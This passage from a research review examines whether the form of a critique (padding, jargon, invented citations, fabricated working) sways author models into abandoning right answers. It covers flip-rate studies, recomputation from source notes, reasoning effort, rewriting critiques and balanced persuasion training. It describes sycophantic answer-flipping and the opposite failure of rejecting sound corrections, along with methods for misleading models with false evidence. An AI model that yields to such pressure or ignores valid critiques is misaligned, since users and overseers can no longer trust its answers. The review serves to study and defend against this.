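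A brief literature search found no experiment that counts how many of a critique's statements an author model checks, or that adds true statements to a critique while keeping its one false statement fixed. It therefore remains a conjecture that a critique's form sways models because its statements take effort to check. In experiments by Ming and colleagues, reasoning models resisted invented studies better than other models did. That would fit the conjecture, but the reasoning models may also have been better at the questions.

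### What each explanation predicts

| | Form is a clue | Preference training rewards form | Checking is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Already respond to form | Respond weakly, and more strongly after preference training | Respond when they don't check |
| Valid critiques | Form changes acceptance in the same direction as the flip rate | Appealing form raises acceptance too | Form does little or lowers acceptance, because there is no error to hide |
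| Questions with an easy check | The effect disappears once the model checks | Some effect may remain | The effect shrinks, unless the critique buries the false step |

No study has yet measured the effect of form at each stage of training. The closest evidence on base models comes from an experiment on wording by Yao and colleagues. Base models generally shifted further after "I insist the answer is B" than after "I think the answer might be B", but a professor who "insisted" moved them less than one who "said". Models therefore respond somewhat to wording before preference training, although these phrases also express different degrees of confidence, which is partly content.

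*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies components in Llama-3.1-8B through which a stated opinion influences the answer. These components already existed in the base version, and their effects were about a third stronger in the assistant version, so later training amplified the response to an opinion but did not create it.

It is less clear where the tendency to give up an answer in conversation comes from. Yao and colleagues tested base models and assistants with a user who said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models mostly kept their right answers, and the assistants gave up many more. In the Tülu 3 family, this increase was already present after training on example answers, and preference training reduced it.

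*Don't Blame The Preferences* used rebuttals that named a wrong answer and reports high flip rates in base models too. The table lists its rates for school mathematics first, then for medical questions.

| Model family | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.6 / 66.1% | 37.0 / 86.0% | 30.7 / 83.5% | 25.2 / 80.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 76.8 / 84.1% | 46.9 / 86.7% | 53.5 / 82.2% | 60.6 / 81.6% |
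| Tülu 3 8B | 54.6 / 61.2% | 27.6 / 79.6% | 23.0 / 69.9% | 24.6 / 71.9% |

Preference training lowered the flip rate in five of the six comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is the main reason models change their answers when challenged. However, the prompt may partly explain the high rates for base models. When a rebuttal followed a base model's answer, the prompt ended with "Revised Answer:", which implies that the answer will change.

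Base models gave up answers in mathematics and medicine at similar rates, but every later version kept far more of its answers in mathematics, where a model can redo the calculation, than in medicine. One intermediate version of SmolLM3, which had trained on written-out reasoning, gave up only 8.2% of its mathematics answers but 69.6% of its medical ones. We would expect this if training taught models to check and checking only worked in mathematics. The rates combine plain rebuttals with those that include a justification or citation, so they don't show whether form matters less where checking is easy.

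There is even less evidence on valid critiques, and most of it comes from models that judged claims or answers. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, a relevant explanation made judges accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones. This is easier to explain if models use form as a clue or have a learned taste for it than if form hides errors, although the explanations also added content. Khurana and colleagues found the opposite effect with citations, which seemed to make three models more likely to reject both true and false claims. A taste for scholarly-looking text would not produce that result, but a model might react that way if it had learned to associate unfamiliar citations with invented ones, because a citation would then be evidence against the claim.

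## What makes author models less responsive to the form of a critique?

An author model that works out the answer again should be hard to sway with padding or an invented citation. Most safeguards try to encourage this by changing what the model reads, giving it more room to reason, or training it. Researchers have nearly always tested these safeguards on wrong feedback in general, so a good result shows only that a model gives in less often. Its flip rate could fall equally for plain and embellished critiques, which would leave the effect of form unchanged.

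### Recomputing from the source

Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested recomputation with shopping problems. In one, 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each cost $46. During a first session, Kwon planted a false subtotal of $27 for the pens, which led the model to a total of $55. A new session then received only a short note about the first session and a message disputing the result. The note either kept the wrong total and dropped the prices or, in the version Kwon calls source-first, kept the quantities and prices and dropped the total.

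When the message correctly identified the pens subtotal as the error, Llama-3.1-8B and Grok 4.3 found the right total in 99% to 100% of trials with the source-first note. They never found it with a note that contained only the wrong total, even when Kwon padded that note to at least the length of the source-first note.

Kwon then sent misleading messages to models with source-first notes. The score is the share of trials in which the model still gave the true total, so 1.00 means the message never misled it.

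| Misleading message | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong total, stated once as fact | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong total, repeated over four turns | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong value with fabricated working | 0.27 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The fabricated working, which presented the false subtotal as verified, misled Sonnet in about 10 of 96 trials, while the bare wrong total never did. This comes close to comparing a plain objection with an embellished one, but the working also adds a false reason. Llama accepted the wrong total more often after the repeated bare claim than after the fabricated working, even though its note contained the correct prices throughout, so a small model can be misled without anything that looks like evidence.

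The stronger models may have succeeded by largely ignoring the messages. With a source-first note, all three models also gave the right total every time after a plain "are you sure?". They were solving an easy problem afresh, with no earlier answer in view to defend. If a model can't solve the problem, it may repeat its mistake when it recomputes and ignore a sound critique.

The note also has to contain everything the calculation needs. When Kwon made the shopping lists too long for the note to hold every item, all three models failed every time. When Llama wrote the notes itself, with instructions to keep the facts and leave out the conclusion, recovery ranged from 49% to 88%.

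In an author-reviewer loop, the same procedure would put the question and the objection into a new session without the first answer. In the counting example, the model would read "You should not subtract the 6" without seeing 47, and would have to do the count itself. Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side comparison also took the model out of the conversation, but showed it both answers.

### More reasoning before the reply

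*Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn, 2026) tested OpenAI models on two introductory physics questions. One asked for the speed of a basketball at the bottom of a ramp, and the other asked which path in a picture a ball would follow after its string broke. The researchers wrote an answer for each option, inserted one into the chat as if the model had given it, and used another as the user's rebuttal. They ran every pair of options in both orders, ten times each.

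Swapping the two answers helps to separate agreement from understanding. Write x → y for a conversation in which the model's supposed answer is x and the rebuttal argues for y. The sycophancy index averages over all n pairs of options:

$$\text{Syc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\{x,y\}} \min\big(P(\text{final answer } y \mid x \to y),\; P(\text{final answer } x \mid y \to x)\big).$$

A model scores 1 if it always sides with the rebuttal and 0 if it always settles on the better answer, because then it never follows the rebuttal in both directions. But a model that never changes its answer also scores 0, so the index can't distinguish good judgement from stubbornness.

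The table gives GPT-5's results on the picture question at four settings of reasoning effort. The flip rate at minimal effort is calculated from the paper's other indices.

| Reasoning effort | Right without a rebuttal | Flip rate | Right rebuttals accepted | Discrimination | Sycophancy index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 37.5% | 7% | 15% | 8 pp | 0 |
| Low | 52.5% | 38% | 70% | 32 pp | 0.10 |
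| Medium | 80.0% | 23% | 90% | 67 pp | 0.09 |
| High | 77.5% | 8% | 100% | 92 pp | 0.06 |

At minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 gave up few right answers because it rarely gave up any answer, right or wrong. At high effort its flip rate was about the same, but it accepted every right rebuttal. Its ability to tell right rebuttals from wrong ones improved with each increase in effort, even though its sycophancy index was lowest at minimal effort.

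More reasoning effort didn't always help. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the family, followed every rebuttal on the picture question at all four effort settings, probably because it couldn't interpret the picture. On the ramp question, its index fell from 0.53 at minimal effort to 0.03 or less at the other three settings. Newer models also did better on the ramp question. GPT-4.1-mini's index was 0.83, while GPT-5-mini's was 0 at every setting.

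Dunlap and colleagues tested models from 2025 on only two questions and didn't calculate statistical significance. Each flip rate in the table is based on 40 replies. The researchers also worded the rebuttal to each option in only one way, so the experiment tests the effect of wrong feedback in general, not of its form.

Visible reasoning seems to help mainly by getting models to accept more sound objections, as longer replies did in *Room to Reconsider*. In that experiment, however, Qwen3-4B gave up 38.7% of its right answers when the length limit cut off its reply, against 12.4% when the reply was complete. Harder questions may explain some of the difference, since they tend to produce longer replies.

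In the closest evidence on form, Ming and colleagues found that reasoning models resisted both scholarly and conversational critiques better than the other models. More reasoning may therefore simply protect against bad objections of every kind.

### Rewriting the critique and running its code

Another safeguard would be to have a separate model restate each critique as short, plain claims before the author model reads it. A brief literature search found no test of this, but the counting example illustrates its possible benefits and limits.

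Rewriting would reduce the one-sentence, padded and jargon versions of the objection to the same two claims, that you should not subtract the 6 and that the answer is 53. The author model would receive the same message each time, so padding and jargon could no longer have any effect. But the model could still accept the claims. At best, rewriting makes an embellished critique as persuasive as a plain one, and plain verdicts alone led the chemistry model tested by Aneesh and colleagues to abandon many of its right answers.

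A rewrite of a critique should preserve what its equations and citations claim. In this example, it should state the reviewer's false rule that the number of integers in either of two sets is always the sum of the two counts. That rule is the part the author model can most easily refute, and a rewrite that kept only "the answer is 53" would lose it. The rewrite should also keep the claim that a 2019 article makes this point, so that a model with a search tool can look for the article. Deleting all citations would remove genuine sources along with invented ones.

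The rewriting model could also make the objection worse by adding a reason the reviewer never gave. For example, it might turn "You should not subtract the 6" into "No number is divisible by both 3 and 5".

Running the reviewer's code would expose a program that crashes or prints something other than the reviewer reported, but not the double counting in the snippet that prints 53. A better check compares the reviewer's rule with a direct count for many different limits:

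```python
for limit in range(1, 101):
    rule = limit // 3 + limit // 5
    count = sum(n % 3 == 0 or n % 5 == 0 for n in range(1, limit + 1))
    if rule != count:
        print(limit, rule, count)   # prints 15 8 7
        break
```

The program stops at 15, the first limit at which the rule fails. A test that stopped at 10 would have supported the reviewer's claim. The check also depends on translating the question into code correctly. Someone who read "divisible by 3 or 5" as excluding multiples of both would write a program that prints 41.

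*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues for such checks in general, because a test gives the reader a practical way to find out that an output is wrong, while an explanation describes why it might be right. But executable checks leave gaps, such as requirements that nobody wrote down. The same work warns that an uncalibrated confidence percentage "adds persuasive precision without dependable information". A reviewer model that says it is 95% sure may not have added any evidence to its critique.

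*CIVER* (2026) describes a different way to check a critique of a program. A model scores how likely the critique is to be valid, then scores it again after the alleged fault is repaired, after unrelated changes, and after changes that preserve the program's behaviour. A valid critique's score should fall after the repair and stay steady after the other changes.

This could expose a critique that earns its score through form alone, because its wording is the same before and after the repair. But it might not expose a specific mistake. If the author model's program subtracts the 6 and the scoring model wrongly believes that it shouldn't, removing the subtraction would lower the critique's score, just as if the complaint had been right.

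### Training models to resist and to accept

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models both to resist persuasion and to accept it. They first had two small models discuss trivia questions. At each turn, the model acting as persuader wrote one reply that used logic, one that appealed to emotion and one that tried to establish credibility. The model being persuaded wrote one reply inclined to accept and one inclined to resist. Each reply led to further replies, so the discussion formed a tree.

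A reply earned a point for giving the right answer, plus the points of all the replies that descended from it. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies. They balanced the examples because resisting was better more often than accepting. For comparison, they trained other versions only to resist or only to accept.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B. The first column of figures is the share of cases in which an opponent persuaded the model to accept misinformation. The others give its accuracy on trivia questions before and after a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?".

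| Training | Misinformation adopted | Accuracy before challenge | Accuracy after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

Training a model only to resist challenges almost stopped its accuracy from falling after a challenge, but mainly because it gave fewer right answers beforehand. Its accuracy before the challenge had a standard deviation of 28 points over three training runs, so at least one run probably went badly wrong. Balanced training prevented the fall without reducing accuracy before the challenge. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions, it raised average accuracy over three models from 48.9% to 63.9%.

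This training could plausibly reduce the effect of form. The persuaders used the same three styles to argue for right and wrong answers, so style was a poor guide to which replies the model should accept. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that whether a trained model changed its answer depended on the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the proposed one, not on how confident the reply sounded. They didn't vary the form of a fixed argument, so this is only indirect evidence.

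Later work has kept the two-sided approach. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) describes one training set that rewards resistance to misinformation and a larger one that also rewards giving way to correct appeals. The two sides are not always balanced, however. In *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about audio, three quarters of the 5,000 training examples concern misleading feedback and one quarter concern corrections. The paper defines success as a fall in the harm done by misleading feedback.

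Training a model both to resist pressure and to accept evidence doesn't always improve both abilities. Ma and colleagues trained four small models this way and tested each on four datasets. In 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the two abilities did not improve together. Llama-3.1-8B improved at both on questions about little-known subjects, where its flip rate fell by 46.9 points and its acceptance of reference notes rose by 13.5 points. On algebra word problems, its acceptance rose by 7.3 points, but its flip rate also rose by 11.1 points.

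Training only against pressure can make a model give up right answers more often. Qwen3-8B started with the lowest flip rate, but after this training it gave up more right answers on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points.

They tested the effect of form directly by presenting the same supporting material either as "Here is a reference note" or as the user's own claim, beginning "I think". Before training against pressure, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 79.8% of its wrong answers on the algebra problems after the note and 77.8% after the user's claim. The training lowered acceptance by 18.3 points for the note and by 53.2 for the claim. The model had apparently learned to discount an opening that users had used to apply pressure, even when a correct worked solution followed it.

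So training meant to reduce sycophancy made this model more responsive to the form of a sound critique. The wording gives some information about where the material came from, but the material included the full working, which the model could check. The effect didn't extend to the fact-checking dataset, where acceptance fell by about 50 points with either wording.

### The cost of resisting too much

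A model can resist wrong critiques by resisting all critiques. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt an answer endorsed by a user with how often they adopt one endorsed by a reliable source. For half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the endorsed answer was right. Measures against sycophancy lowered both rates, and the sizes of the two drops had a correlation of 0.87 across frontier models.

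*Room to Reconsider* reports a similar result from steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. Steering cut Qwen3-4B's flip rate from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the share of wrong answers corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. It did not improve accuracy after the challenge. Telling the model not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect on either rate.

How much resistance is worth having depends on how often the author model is right. If a reviewer objects to every answer, a is the share of first answers that are right, A is the share of wrong answers corrected and F is the flip rate, then the change in accuracy is

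$$(1 - a)A - aF.$$

Objections therefore help only when A/F is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that is right 66% of the time gains only if it corrects wrong answers at more than about twice the rate at which it abandons right ones. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the correction rate must be more than 19 times the abandonment rate. Strong author models should thus be harder to persuade, unless the reviewer objects mainly to answers that are wrong.

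Even an accurate review is of little use if the author model doesn't use it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising copies of gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In a pipeline, one copy planned, another solved the problem and a third reviewed the solution. In a group discussion, three copies criticised a shared answer that any of them could revise and all three had to approve.

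Reviewer precision is the share of warnings that point to a real error. Uptake is the share of useful critiques followed by a changed answer, whether or not the new answer was right.

| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer precision | 0.861 | 0.644 |
| Uptake of useful critiques | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair rate after review | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers kept after a false warning | 92% | 71% |
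| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline had a more precise reviewer than the group discussion and abandoned fewer right answers, but it solved fewer problems because it left two thirds of the useful critiques unused. The group discussion revised 29% of right answers after a false warning and generated about 50% more text. Some of its uptake of critiques was due to its rules, which let any participant replace the shared answer.

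Yang and colleagues then required the solver to acknowledge each critique, which lowered uptake from 33.6% to 17.5% and the share of problems solved to 82.5%. The solver could acknowledge a critique without changing its answer, so designers can't rely on written responses to objections to make the author model reason more carefully.

Placing the critique directly in the solver's working context gave 22.7% uptake and 86.3% of problems solved. The researchers describe this as a partial recovery, but uptake was higher only than in the acknowledgement version and remained below that of the original pipeline. They didn't vary the critiques' length, vocabulary or layout, but the results suggest that an author model's response depends partly on how the system delivers a critique. A safeguard that rewrites or relocates critiques therefore needs testing on sound critiques as well.
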